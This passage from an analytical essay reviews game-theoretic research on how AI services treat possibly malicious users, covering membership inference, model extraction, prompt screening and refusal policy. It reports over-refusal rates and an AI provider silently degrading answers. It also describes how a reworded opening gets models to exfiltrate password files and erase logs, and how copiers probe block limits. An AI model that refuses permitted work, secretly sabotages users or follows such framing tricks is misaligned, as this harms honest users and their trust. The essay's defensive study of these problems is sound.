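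Two curves describe the proposed equilibrium. The service blocks a user as soon as the variance reaches *U*(π). A malicious user keeps mimicking while the variance is below *L*(π) and sometimes attacks when it is above. The attacker thus acts when the variance is high, whereas the pretender in the pricing game gives up when the stakes fall. *L* rises with reputation, so a trusted attacker waits for more informative explanations, while *U* falls or stays level. Kumari and colleagues give conditions under which they say these curves form the game's unique Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each side's choice depends only on the current variance and belief.

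### A formula for blocking a known attacker

The most usable result is the highest variance that the service will accept from a user it knows to be malicious. Blocking raises the service's payoff from *sv* to *kv* per unit of time, at a fixed cost *c*. With a discount rate of *r*, the limit is

*u* = β / (β − 1) × *c*(*r* − μ) / (*k* − *s*),

where β is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ = *r*. The second fraction is the variance at which blocking would just repay its cost. The first makes the service wait for a higher value, as in the pricing game.

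Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an explanation method that traces a prediction back through the model's layers to the input. For LRP, the 2022 paper sets *c* at 1.001, *k* at 5.38 and *s* at 5. With the 4% discount rate, zero trend and 20% volatility from the earlier pricing example, β is 2. Blocking then breaks even at a variance of 1.001 × 0.04 / 0.38 = 0.105, and the service blocks at twice that, 0.211. If the volatility were 40%, it would block at 0.393.

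The formula does not include the loss *g* from a successful attack, so unless the modeller includes that loss in *k*, a service that an attack could ruin will wait as long as one that an attack would hardly affect.

### What the simulations found

In their 2022 paper, Kumari and colleagues test the game on MobileNet, an image-recognition model, using explanations of its predictions for 500 pictures of flowers. The service blocked the simulated attacker in time under three explanation methods, but the attacker succeeded under the fourth, Gradient\*Input, which multiplies each feature by the prediction's sensitivity to it. However, the researchers chose different payoffs for each method, so the results cannot show which method is safer. The difference *k* − *s* is 0.38 for LRP and 5 for Gradient\*Input, which by the formula makes the limit *u* 13 times as high for LRP.

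The 2024 paper uses five datasets: Purchase (shopping histories), Texas (hospital discharge records), Adult (US census records), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). For each dataset, Kumari and colleagues trained a model and generated explanations with Gradient\*Input, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used the variances for the test records to estimate μ and σ, and simulated 100 stages of the game.

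In those stages, a program draws a random series of variances, and no real or simulated user queries the model. The estimates of μ and σ come from differences between unrelated records, which may not resemble the changes an attacker would see from one query to the next.

Attack accuracy in the table is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies. Kumari and colleagues describe most of the results only as above or below 50%.

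| Dataset | Equilibrium reported | Accuracy with Gradient\*Input | Accuracy with the other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Yes | Above 50% | 100% |
| Texas | Yes | Above 50% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | Above 50% | Not discussed |
| Adult | Yes | Above 50% | Above 50% only with LRP |
| CIFAR-10 | No | Not above 50% | Below 50% |

Kumari and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to large fluctuations in the variance, which they say make the target hard for an attacker to reach.

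Kumari and colleagues also ran the game on artificial data with 10 to 6,000 features. With two classes and a large model, accuracy was above 50% for 1,000 features but below 50% for 100 and 6,000. When a small model had to distinguish 100 classes, it learned so badly that the service's belief stayed at 1 and the service never added noise. Training for longer raised accuracy on Adult, made no difference on Texas and lowered it on Purchase. They conclude from this that overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, does not necessarily help the attacker.

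### A reputation that cannot fall below one half

Both papers print the following rule for updating the belief while the user keeps querying:

π′ = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)*R*).

If the user attacks, the service's belief that the user is not malicious drops to 0. If the service starts out 99% sure that a user is malicious (π = 0.01) and *R* is 1, the rule gives 1/1.99, or about 0.50.

The rule printed in the 2024 paper is wrong under both the paper's own explanation and Gryglewicz and Kolb's definition of *R*. The paper explains the rule as the probability that an honest user sends queries, divided by the total for honest and malicious users. Under that explanation, an *R* of 1 means that malicious users are as sure to send queries as honest ones, so the queries reveal nothing and the belief should stay at 0.01. In Gryglewicz and Kolb's work, *R* is the probability that a malicious user stops, so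 an *R* of 1 should raise the belief to 1.

On the first reading, the mistake is a missing division by π. Bayes' rule multiplies *R* by the odds that the user is malicious, (1 − π)/π, but the printed rule multiplies *R* by the probability, 1 − π, and then treats the result as odds. The error is small when nearly everyone is honest. For example, with a prior of 0.95 and *R* equal to 1, the printed rule gives 0.952 instead of 0.95.

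The error is serious at low priors. Since (1 − π)*R* cannot exceed 1, a user who has not yet attacked can never have a reputation below 0.5. If the service starts with a belief of 0.01 and applies the rule repeatedly with *R* equal to 1, its belief rises to 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.80. These four updates should have left the belief at 0.01, but they bring a service that was almost certain it faced an attacker to the cutoff for full answers in the earlier examples. In this game, the service would also have reduced the noise at every step.

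Another problem is that *R* does not measure any difference in how the two types of user behave, because Kumari and colleagues calculate it from the distribution of the explanation variance and give both types the same variance process. They also say that the belief stays constant while malicious users mimic honest ones, but under the printed rule it stays constant only if it is already 1.

### Why a good reputation brings an earlier block

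In this model, *U* falls as π rises, so the service tolerates less from a user who is more likely to be honest. It should tolerate more, as it does in the pricing game. The 2022 paper twice describes *U* as increasing when it sets out the game, but as non-increasing when it gives the intuition and states its first theorem. The 2024 paper describes *U* only as non-increasing.

Both papers' explanation for the fall is that a user is "less likely to be honest" when the variance is near the threshold and π is large. But π is the probability that the user is honest, so a large π cannot be a reason to think the user dishonest.

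The fall actually comes from the way the papers calculate *U*. They give the service the full reward for catching an attacker, however likely the user is to be honest. They also require the option of blocking to be worth nothing when the variance is at *L*. With the numbers used above, and with a factor of *c* restored that the printed formula for *U* omits, these conditions give

*U* = 0.105 × (*J*³ + 2) / (2*J*³ + 1), where *J* = *L*/*U*.

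When *L* is close to zero, *U* is 0.211, the same as the limit for a known attacker. *U* falls to 0.179 when *L* is half of *U*, and to 0.105 when the two curves meet. A better reputation raises *L*, which lowers *U*. The service can therefore block its most trusted users at half the variance it would accept from a known attacker.

If the reward counts only when the user really is malicious, the result reverses and the limit rises with reputation, as in the pricing game. A service that expected to learn nothing more would block at 0.42 when π is 0.5, twice its limit for a known attacker.

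The payoff table has a related flaw. A blocked honest user still receives *Pv*, and the service still receives *sv*, as if the customer had never left. If the service instead lost *sv* by blocking an honest customer, blocking could benefit it only when (1 − π)(*k* − *s*) exceeded π*s*. With the payoffs for LRP, catching an attacker adds 0.38 to the service's payoff and losing an honest customer subtracts 5. The service would then block nobody, at any variance, unless π was below about 0.07.

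### Do the two curves form an equilibrium?

For the curves to form an equilibrium, the attacker's must be a best reply to *U*. Kumari and colleagues define it by

*L* = λ(*r* − μ) / *P*,

where λ is the malicious user's payoff from stopping. This equation makes an attack worth exactly as much as mimicking forever without ever being blocked. *U* does not appear in it, so the malicious user takes the service's blocking rule into account only if λ already reflects that rule.

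In the 2024 paper's simulations, λ is *L*(0.8 log(2π) + π)/*b*, where *b* is a number chosen separately for each explanation method. This λ is proportional to *L*, so *L* cancels from both sides of the equation, and the equation no longer determines where the curve lies. To draw a curve, the simulation has to take a variance from somewhere else. The curve rises with reputation only because the assumed λ increases with π.

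In the papers, the equilibrium is the point where two further curves converge, one for the most informative explanations the user might receive and one for the least informative. The finding that CIFAR-10 has no equilibrium therefore means only that these curves did not converge in the simulation. Kumari and colleagues also say that the equilibrium exists if the service does not block the user first. But blocking is one of the service's possible moves, so an equilibrium should cover those cases too.

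### What the accuracy figures measure

The accuracy test used only records from the training data and counted a success whenever the variance of a record's explanation was below the cutoff *u*. Because the test included no outside records, it could not produce false positives, and an attacker who labelled every record a training record would score 100%. The perfect scores on Purchase and Texas may reflect real leaks or a cutoff that was too high.

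Low scores are just as hard to interpret, and a score below 50% on CIFAR-10 does not show that the data was safe. Suppose an attack identifies 40% of training records but wrongly flags only 1% of outside ones. If the two groups are equal in size, about 98% of the records it flags are training records, which would be a serious breach of privacy.

The cutoff also depends on payoffs unrelated to the data. By the formula for *u*, doubling the cost of a block doubles the cutoff. More training records may then fall below it and raise the reported accuracy, even though the model and its explanations are the same. Kumari and colleagues also use *u*, which is the service's limit, to calculate the attacker's accuracy, although they assume that the attacker uses a separate threshold to end the game.

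The conclusion about overfitting is based on the same measure. A change in training can alter the variances of training and outside records at the same time, so testing only training records cannot show whether the two groups became easier to tell apart.

### Which conclusions survive

The formula for blocking a known attacker is sound, given its assumptions. It correctly implies that a service should wait longer if it loses more by blocking or if the variance is volatile, and act sooner if catching an attacker is worth more. The general framing is also useful, because a user who collects explanations over time faces a stopping problem, and a service that can add noise as well as block has more choices than the service in the pricing game.

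The claim that explanations can leak membership is also well supported, but the evidence comes from separate work that *DeepLeak* cites. The game adds no reliable evidence on how much explanations leak or which methods leak most. The falling *U* and the claim of a unique equilibrium should be set aside until somebody reworks the model with the correct belief rule and a penalty for blocking honest users.

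Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues published a later version, *Towards a Game-Theoretic Understanding of Explanation-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, as a book chapter in 2025. The objections above concern the 2022 and 2024 texts.

### A medical chatbot that can ask questions

A chatbot that doubts a user's intentions can ask why the user wants the information. *Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots* (Bimaj, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, adds this option to a signalling game. The chatbot can answer, refuse or ask for clarification up to three times. Each question takes time, and a malicious user may lie to appear innocent.

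The payoffs are symmetrical. Answering an honest user earns the chatbot *r* and refusing one costs it *r*, while refusing an attacker earns it *k* and answering one costs it *k*. If it cannot ask questions, the chatbot should answer when

π ≥ *k* / (*k* + *r*).

The thesis states this cutoff in terms of 1 − π, the probability that the user is an attacker. It has the same form as the cutoff for a service with no signal. Bimaj sets *r* at 2 and *k* at 1, which values help at twice the harm. The cutoff for π is then one third, so the chatbot will answer a user who is almost twice as likely to be malicious as honest. This policy is generous for medical advice, and it follows entirely from the values chosen for *r* and *k*.

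Bimaj adds clarifying questions to the model, giving the first a value of 0.7(π*k* + (1 − π)*r*) − 0.05 and the second the same formula with 0.2 in place of 0.7. The thesis describes both multipliers as rough illustrative values. Bimaj reads the cutoffs from the crossing points on a graph. The chatbot answers when π is above 0.61, asks a question when it is between 0.21 and 0.61, and refuses when it is 0.21 or below. After the final question, the cutoff for answering is 0.35, although another passage still gives the cutoff as 0.61.

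These rules do not follow from the printed payoffs. Even if the user is certainly an attacker, the first question is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.35, while refusing is worth 1, so the chatbot should never refuse at the first stage. The cutoff of 0.21 comes from comparing refusal with the second question, which is always worth less than the first.

The cause seems to be that the formula swaps *k* and *r*, since it multiplies the probability of an honest user by the payoff for stopping an attacker. An earlier formula in the thesis pairs them correctly. With the correct pairing, the chatbot should answer when π is above about 0.72, refuse when it is below about 0.09, and ask a question in between. This range for questions is much wider than the one Bimaj uses.

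For the practical test, Bimaj assembled about 10,000 queries from a public collection of medical questions and a set of potentially harmful prompts. ChatGPT rated 2,000 of them on a scale from honest to adversarial. Bimaj trained a simple text classifier on 1,600 of these ratings and tested it on the other 400. The classifier found 47 of the 83 queries in the attacker category, a recall of 0.566, and 92% of the queries it flagged as attacks were in that category. When applied to all of the roughly 10,000 queries, it put more than half in the range where the chatbot asks for clarification.

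These figures measure agreement with ChatGPT's assessment of the wording. Nobody knows what the people who wrote the queries intended, so the test cannot show how well the chatbot infers a user's type. A worried parent and a poisoner might ask the same question about a dangerous dose, and the classifier would give both the same score.

The chatbot also rates each new question separately. In one example, it gives the first question an attacker probability of 0.56 and asks for clarification, then gives the second 0.9 and refers the user to a doctor. A Bayesian chatbot would combine the evidence from both questions, as a monitor does when it adds up alarms.

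Bimaj discusses attackers who adapt. One chart shows queries becoming more malicious from stage to stage, as an attacker first tests the chatbot and then exploits what the tests revealed. Another shows queries becoming less malicious, as an attacker grows more cautious. The thesis treats both patterns as possible strategies, but it does not work out which is the best reply to the chatbot's rule or test either with real attackers. It therefore provides a rule for choosing a response at a given belief, but not the equilibrium that a signalling game is meant to supply.

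### Choosing which prompts to check

Checking every prompt uses computing power and makes honest users wait. In *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems*, Huang, Meng and Jia (2025) ask which prompts a service should check. Their system has small "edge" servers near the users and a large language model on a central cloud server. An edge server can run a detector on a prompt and discard it if it looks malicious, so the cloud server doesn't have to process it.

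The game has several stages. In each, users choose an edge server, and the server's owner chooses which waiting prompts to check. Honest users want quick answers, malicious users want to waste computing power, and the owner wants to keep delays short and use little computing power.

Huang and colleagues assume that malicious users send harmless or malicious prompts at random. A malicious user who sends a harmless prompt counts as honest for that stage. Malicious users therefore never work out when it would benefit them to mimic honest users. Huang and colleagues also assume that no player knows what the others want. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's use of a Bayesian equilibrium, which requires players to know what each type wants even if they cannot tell who belongs to which type.

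The service's belief depends on its latest detection result and on how closely the prompt resembles stored examples of safe and unsafe prompts. The update has the correct Bayesian form, unlike the rule in the explanation game, but its input probabilities start from preset values and do not come from the users' strategies. The server's owner then estimates how many prompts to check by adding them one at a time until the extra cost passes a limit.

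Unlike Kumari and colleagues, Huang and colleagues built a working system, with three edge servers and a cloud server running the model Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. They first tested the detector on 262 malicious and 200 harmless prompts and scored it by F1, which combines the share of malicious prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were malicious. A perfect detector scores 1. The language model's own refusals scored 0.80, and adding the detector raised this to 0.93. The model's output also rose from 43.5 to 46.1 tokens per second, because it no longer processed the discarded prompts.

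A test of the strategy for choosing which prompts to check involved 20 users, four of them malicious, over five stages of 75 seconds. Compared with checking nothing, the strategy reduced honest users' average delay per token by 16.2%, GPU memory use by 17.7% and GPU workload by 17.9%. It also did better on all three measures than checking every prompt.

When Huang and colleagues removed the stored examples, the service had to rely on past results alone. It then wrongly flagged harmless prompts from malicious users, and delays increased. If users mix harmless and malicious requests, a user's reputation doesn't reliably predict whether the next prompt is malicious, so the service also needs evidence from the prompt itself.

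The results for the strategy cover only speed and the amount of computing needed. A service that checks fewer prompts may let more malicious ones through, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many got past. The F1 scores come from tests in which the detector checked every prompt. Attackers who learned which prompts escaped checking could send more of them, but the four attackers in this test kept choosing prompts at random.

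## How should the service answer while it is unsure?

If a service estimates a 70% chance that a user is honest, it can answer fully, refuse, or alter the answer by shortening it, delaying it, introducing errors or adding true but useless material. The right choice depends on how much each response harms an honest user, how much it hinders a malicious one, and what either can learn from it.

### The range of responses

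| Response | Cost to honest users | What malicious users lose | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | None | Nothing | The service trusts them enough |
| Less detailed answer | Detail that some of them need | The most useful detail, such as reasoning to train on | Little, if everyone gets short answers |
| Noise | Some wrong answers | Accuracy, unless they can average the noise out | Nothing, unless they compare answers |
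| Delay | Waiting, which is worst for live products | Little, if they use many accounts | Something, if the delay is unusual |
| Decoy content | Irrelevant material after a false alarm | Queries spent on useless answers | Nothing, unless they recognise the decoy |
| Refusal | One answer | One answer | This request crossed a line |
| Block | All later answers | All later answers, until they open a new account | This account crossed a line |

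Adding a possible response changes the cutoffs for the others. Suppose a full answer is still worth +1 with an honest user and −4 with a malicious one, a refusal is still worth 0, and a partial answer is worth 0.7 with an honest user and −0.5 with a malicious one. The partial answer beats a refusal when 0.7π > 0.5(1 − π), or π above about 0.42. The full answer beats the partial one only when π is above about 0.92. A service that used to answer fully at 0.8 should now give partial answers until it has better evidence, because a partial answer is more useful than a refusal.

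Delaying answers tends to hurt legitimate users more than malicious ones. The copying accounts that Anthropic found averaged under 700 exchanges each. Ten extra seconds per answer would have delayed each account by less than two hours in total, and the accounts could all wait at the same time. The same ten seconds would do far more harm to a retailer whose shoppers are waiting for a chatbot to reply.

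### Visible and hidden responses

A block reveals information about the rule that triggered it. If a service blocks accounts above a fixed daily volume, a copier can sacrifice one account to learn the limit, raising that account's volume a little each day until it is blocked. The service can make the limit harder to learn by using a random threshold or by blocking accounts in batches weeks later, but with delayed batches the copier keeps collecting answers until the service blocks them.

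A silent change avoids this problem but creates another, which Anthropic ran into in June 2026. Its model Claude Fable 5 had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation. Anthropic explains that when a classifier flags a biology request, the request goes to Opus 5, a capable model with less knowledge of dangerous biology, and the user knows about the switch. For requests aimed at developing rival frontier models, however, the company planned to make the model less effective without telling the user.

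Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the announcement and objects to it as a customer who trains small ranking models for his travel site. If Claude gives him bad advice about one of these models, he can't tell whether Claude made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction was applied. By Anthropic's figure, the hidden safeguards affected only 0.03% of developers, but any developer who gets a bad answer can wonder whether they were affected.

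Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts Anthropic's use of visible filters, though it finds them quite sensitive. It calls the hidden filters the damaging part of the safety story. Two days after Ready's post, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the company had backtracked.

Secrecy may also be least effective against the users it targets. A copier with hundreds of accounts can send the same question through several of them and compare the replies, while an honest customer with one account can't run this check and has no reason to think of it.

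### What the service gains by committing itself

In the game where users continue or leave, a malicious user gains 4 from a full answer, nothing from a restricted one and 1 from leaving. At a prior of 0.6, the service gave full answers to one user in four and gained nothing.

If the service announces its policy first and is bound by it, it does best by promising full answers to just under a quarter of users. At 24%, continuing is worth 0.96 to a malicious user, which is less than 1, so all malicious users leave. The service then earns 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 per user, and its earnings approach 0.15 as the share approaches a quarter. At any share *q* above a quarter, every malicious user continues and the service earns *q*(0.6 − 1.6), which is a loss. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and the others respond.

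The promise makes the service hardly any less generous, but it gives malicious users who were indifferent a slight reason to leave. Honest users gain nothing from their departure, because they still get a full answer about one time in four.

At other priors, the commitment earns about 0.25π₀, while answering everybody earns π₀ − 4(1 − π₀), or 5π₀ − 4. The two are equal at π₀ = 4/4.75, about 0.84, and below that the commitment is better. The old cutoff was 0.8, so between 0.8 and 0.84 a service that can commit will restrict customers it would otherwise have answered. At a prior of 0.83, the service gains about 6 per 100 users by doing so, and its honest users lose about 93.

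### Can the promise be credible?

Once the promise has driven malicious users away, the service is restricting three customers in four while knowing that all of them are honest. Giving everyone full answers would raise its earnings from 0.15 to 0.6 per user until malicious users noticed and came back, so its sales department would probably not accept the restrictions for long.

Concern for the future could hold the service to its word. Suppose that new users arrive in each period and can see what share of earlier users got full answers. If the service breaks its promise, it gains 0.45 once. Afterwards nobody believes it, and it earns 0 per period, as it did without commitment, instead of 0.15. With a discount factor δ, keeping the promise is worthwhile if

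0.15 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.45,

which requires δ of at least 0.75. A period here is the time malicious users take to notice a change. If they notice within a month, nearly any company is patient enough. If they take years, few are.

Malicious users can notice a policy only if they can measure its effects. An operator with 100 accounts can easily tell a 24% restriction rate from a 60% one, but a single customer who gets one restricted answer learns almost nothing. A service that wants to deter people should therefore publish its overall policy and keep secret how it will treat a particular account. Anthropic did roughly this with its hidden safeguards, announcing that they existed but not when they applied. The company's quick retreat suggests that customers can make such a policy hard to maintain.

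A company can also commit through software, by training an altered model and putting it behind the API. It then can't easily treat each query differently, though it can replace the model later.

### Noise against copiers

In the explanation game, the service added less noise for users it trusted more. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, ask how much protection a model gains from noise of any kind, relative to the quality customers lose. They score the service's utility and the copier's utility from 0 to 1. When answers are simply right or wrong, the service's utility is the share of its answers that match those of its true model, and the copier's is the share of test questions on which the copy matches the true model. Each pairing of an attack with a defence gives a point on a graph, and a set of these points forms what they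 call the adversary-benignity curve. Points below the 45-degree line are good for the service, because the copy is then worse than what customers receive.

In the first example, the service distorts the answers of a simple classifier symmetrically around its dividing line. Customers get 86% of the true answers, but the copy reaches 92%, so the noise hurts customers more than the copier. In the second example, the copier's queries fall mostly on one side of the line, and the service distorts the two sides unequally. Customers get 98% of the true answers, and the copy reaches only 90%.

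Adding the same level of noise to every answer is a particularly poor defence. Suppose the service reverses each yes-or-no answer with 40% probability. The true model still matches 60% of the answers and any other model matches fewer, so a copier who collects enough answers and picks the model that fits them best will find the true one. Xian and colleagues prove this for any probability below one half. Above one half, the copier learns the wrong model, but most of the answers customers receive are also wrong.

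Noise works better when it is concentrated in one region. Suppose the service answers at random in a region that receives 20% of queries, and another plausible model gives the opposite answer throughout that region and the same answer everywhere else. The random answers fit both models equally well, so the copier must guess which is right. Half the time the copy is perfect, and half the time it is wrong on 20% of queries, so its average error rate is 10%. Customers also get wrong answers to 10% of their queries. This result lies on the 45-degree line, so the service can't reduce the copier's accuracy by more than it reduces the accuracy customers receive.

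Xian and colleagues compare this with published results for a defence that randomises answers close to a classifier's dividing line. With 1,000 queries, customers got about 90% of the true answers and the copy reached about 62%. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80%, which fits the theory quite well. But that defence reversed answers with a probability of 0.48, and the theory needs exactly 0.5. A copier who had narrowed the choice to two models could identify the right one with 95% confidence from about 1,700 of the randomised answers. Real copiers have many more candidates, which may be why the weakness did not show.

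The paper also sets up a full contest in which the copier chooses its queries, the service picks a defence after seeing them, and the copier then trains the best copy it can. In a test on handwritten digits, nearly all the resulting points lay above the line, in the copier's favour. Xian and colleagues attribute this to a design that favours the attacker. But when one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second, after seeing the first move, can't put a side at a disadvantage. A more likely cause is that the service was rewarded only for spoiling the copy, so it had no incentive to protect its customers.

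### Publishing a substitute model

*BODAME* (Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021) has the service move first. The service keeps its true model private and puts a substitute behind the API. The substitute must stay within a set error, ε, of the true model on the inputs honest users send. Within that limit, the service chooses the substitute that makes a copy trained on its answers as bad as possible. This is a bilevel optimisation problem because the service's problem contains the copier's problem of fitting the best copy.

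Two theorems show when the idea fails and when it can work. If the copier's queries cover the same range of inputs as honest users' queries, and the copier can use the same kinds of model as the service, the copy's error is at most ε, so the service can only make the copy worse by making its own product worse. If the two ranges don't overlap, the service can make the copy's error as large as it likes.

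For example, suppose the true model returns whatever number it receives. Honest users send numbers between 0 and 1, and the copier sends numbers between 2 and 3. The substitute is accurate for the honest users but adds 1,000 to every answer between 2 and 3. If the copy's output can't change steeply from one input to the next, its answers between 0 and 1 will also be about 1,000 too high.

The first theorem describes pooling, and the second describes copiers whose queries already distinguish them from honest users. The defence therefore gives copiers a reason to mimic honest users, and it is useless against those who do. It can still help if copiers learn less from queries that look honest.

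Experiments support this. Mori and colleagues trained a model to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 for honest users. When the copier queried it with the digits 7, 8 and 9, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The substitute scored 98.5%, compared with 99.1% for the true model. The protection held when the copier sent new queries of the same kind. In a test on wine ratings, the defence worked well only when the copier's inputs were far from the customers', and rounding the answers had almost no effect at any distance.

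Mori and colleagues assume that the service knows the copier's model type, training method and queries. They describe this as a way to study the limits of defence, though no real service knows this much. The substitute also gives bad answers to any honest customer with unusual inputs, who may be the least able to notice.

Some malicious users want a single wrong prediction rather than a copy of the model, such as a spammer who rewords a message to get it past a filter. A service can defend against them by switching between classifiers. It can estimate the share of doctored inputs by playing repeatedly against a simulated adversary, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely that adversary matches real attackers. It can then choose a classifier that balances accuracy against running cost. If a hardened classifier costs 1 more per query and prevents a loss of 20 on each doctored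 query, it is worth using when more than 5% of queries are doctored.

### Decoys that waste the copier's queries

Noise and substitute models both damage answers. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, leave the answers accurate and try to make the copier ask the wrong questions. For each subject area, they prepared a network of 1,500 topics that are factually correct but useless to the copier, such as the old medical theory of the four humours. Each topic leads only to three others in the network.

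The defence gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, its wording and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes 0.6, the service adds a sentence to its answer that mentions one of the useless topics. Many copying programs use names from one answer to decide what to ask next, so they start asking about that topic. In one medical test, the service began adding these sentences after five queries, and by the 200th, over 90% of the copier's queries since the fifth had gone to useless topics.

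Dai and Dong tested the trap with GPT-4.1 as the model under attack and a much smaller Llama model as the copy. The table gives averages over five sets of medical, financial and legal questions, with 500 queries by the copier.

| Defence | Copy's agreement with the model | Loss of quality for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0% |
| Noise in the answers | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| Watermarked answers | 43.1% | 4.8% |
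| Detection followed by rate limits | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| HoneypotNet, an earlier trap | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Useless topics | 37.8% | 0% |

The 6.2-point fall means that a copier needs many more queries to reach the same agreement. On medical questions, a copier who faced the trap reached 57.2% agreement after 1,000 queries, while one copying an undefended model reached 62.3% after only 500. On one set of financial questions, however, noise raised the copy's agreement from 28.4% to 33.7%.

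The trap depends on copiers reading the answers before choosing their next question. It had almost no effect on those who used a fixed list or imitated ordinary traffic. Copiers can also start a new session before suspicion builds up. When they split the 500 queries over 20 sessions, the reduction on medical questions shrank from about 8 points to 1.1, which is within the margin of error. Real campaigns already use many accounts and send millions of queries, while Dai and Dong estimate that a network of this size absorbs about 1,500. Discarding answers that seemed irrelevant backfired on the copier because it also threw away many good ones.

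None of 8,242 harmless benchmark questions set off the alarm. However, the detector scored them one at a time, and part of the score grows only as a session continues. In a separate check on heavy users, 95% of scores were at or below 0.57, close to the threshold of 0.6. The formula also divides by the copier's total number of queries, which a real service would not know.

Still, in a false alarm, an honest customer only sees one odd but true sentence, so a service can justify such a response at a much higher π than a block.

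### Judging the answer instead of the user

When users want help with a crime, the harm comes from what a particular answer contains. The cutoff for answering is *h* / (*b* + *h*), so if a request could do almost no harm whoever sent it, *h* is close to zero and the service can answer without judging the user.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show how relying on stated purpose can mislead a model. They gave three leading models two versions of a request that differed only in the opening words. Both versions asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, download them and erase the access logs. All three models refused one version and carried out the other. A malicious user can choose the opening words as easily as a legitimate user can, so in equilibrium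 those words carry no information about the user's type.

Their framework rates the technical substance of a request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A model that checks code for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack. It contributes more if it writes a program that exploits those weaknesses, and it completes most of the attack if it finds targets and runs the program. A company can then set its own rule for which requests to allow. One strict example allows only requests with low risk and at least a moderate benefit to defenders.

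In signalling terms, the first three scales help to estimate *h* and the fourth estimates *b*. The fifth is closer to *H*(*s*), the probability that an honest user behaves this way, and Linder and colleagues accept that a rare request is weak evidence of malice. Their framework therefore reduces the need to guess at intent but does not entirely remove it. Experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker can split a job into steps that each look minor.

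OpenAI has built a related idea into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter question asking for the same information. The newer method teaches a model to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

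During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt is scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Among answers with a safety score of 1, a curt refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1, and an overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to look for the most helpful answer that breaks no rule. The user's intent matters only if they openly state a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse.

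Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. In 2,000 comparisons, human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%. GPT-5, trained by the new method, also made mistakes that were less serious than o3's. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways. The study measures how models treat suspicious text rather than malicious people, because it sorted prompts into harmless, ambiguous and malicious by their wording.

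A good partial answer can be worth more to a service than the power to make a binding promise. Suppose the partial answer from the start of this section is worth 1.5 to an honest user and 0.5 to a malicious one. At a prior of 0.6, without a binding promise, only about 13% of malicious users stay, compared with 37.5% before. The service earns 0.39 per user instead of 0, and honest users get 1.57 instead of 0.875. Adding a binding promise would raise the service's earnings only to about 0.45. These numbers are invented, but in general a malicious user who can get only the harmless part of an answer has little reason to stay and pretend.

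That argument fails when the harmless part is what the malicious user wants. Someone trying to copy the model can use safe, helpful answers about sales figures, and no single answer is harmful. Against extraction, the equivalent of a partial answer is one that omits the model's reasoning, but honest users may want that reasoning too.

Other researchers try to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards refusals that give a reason and offer a safe alternative.

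### How often services refuse honest users

Refusals are now fairly rare on everyday traffic. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three models with downloadable weights refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. Some of those refusals were probably right, because the collection may still contain harmful requests.

The rates are much higher for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models refuse at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of this kind, but between 15.2% and 45.2% in a newer one called FalseReject. Progress on the old test evidently doesn't carry over to the new one.

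Biologists can fare even worse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on research prompts about protein design that differed only in the protein concerned. The models refused about 30% of the prompts overall, with individual rates ranging from under 1% to about 95% for Kimi K2.6. A third of the prompts concerned ordinary human proteins, so Kimi K2.6 must have refused more than four in five of those. How often an honest researcher is refused therefore depends heavily on which company's model they use.

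Refusals also add up when software works through a long task by itself, because a single refusal can stop the whole task. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of steps and the refusals are independent, a 20-step task fails about a third of the time.

A model can refuse often and still be bad at telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Weidener and colleagues score models by subtracting the refusal rate on ordinary prompts from the rate on prompts about dangerous organisms and toxins. Pawlick and colleagues use the same measure, β − α, for a lie detector. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at catching the dangerous prompts. The measure counts every refusal of a dangerous-sounding prompt as a success, but those prompts still had a legitimate research purpose, so some of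 those refusals may be wrongful.

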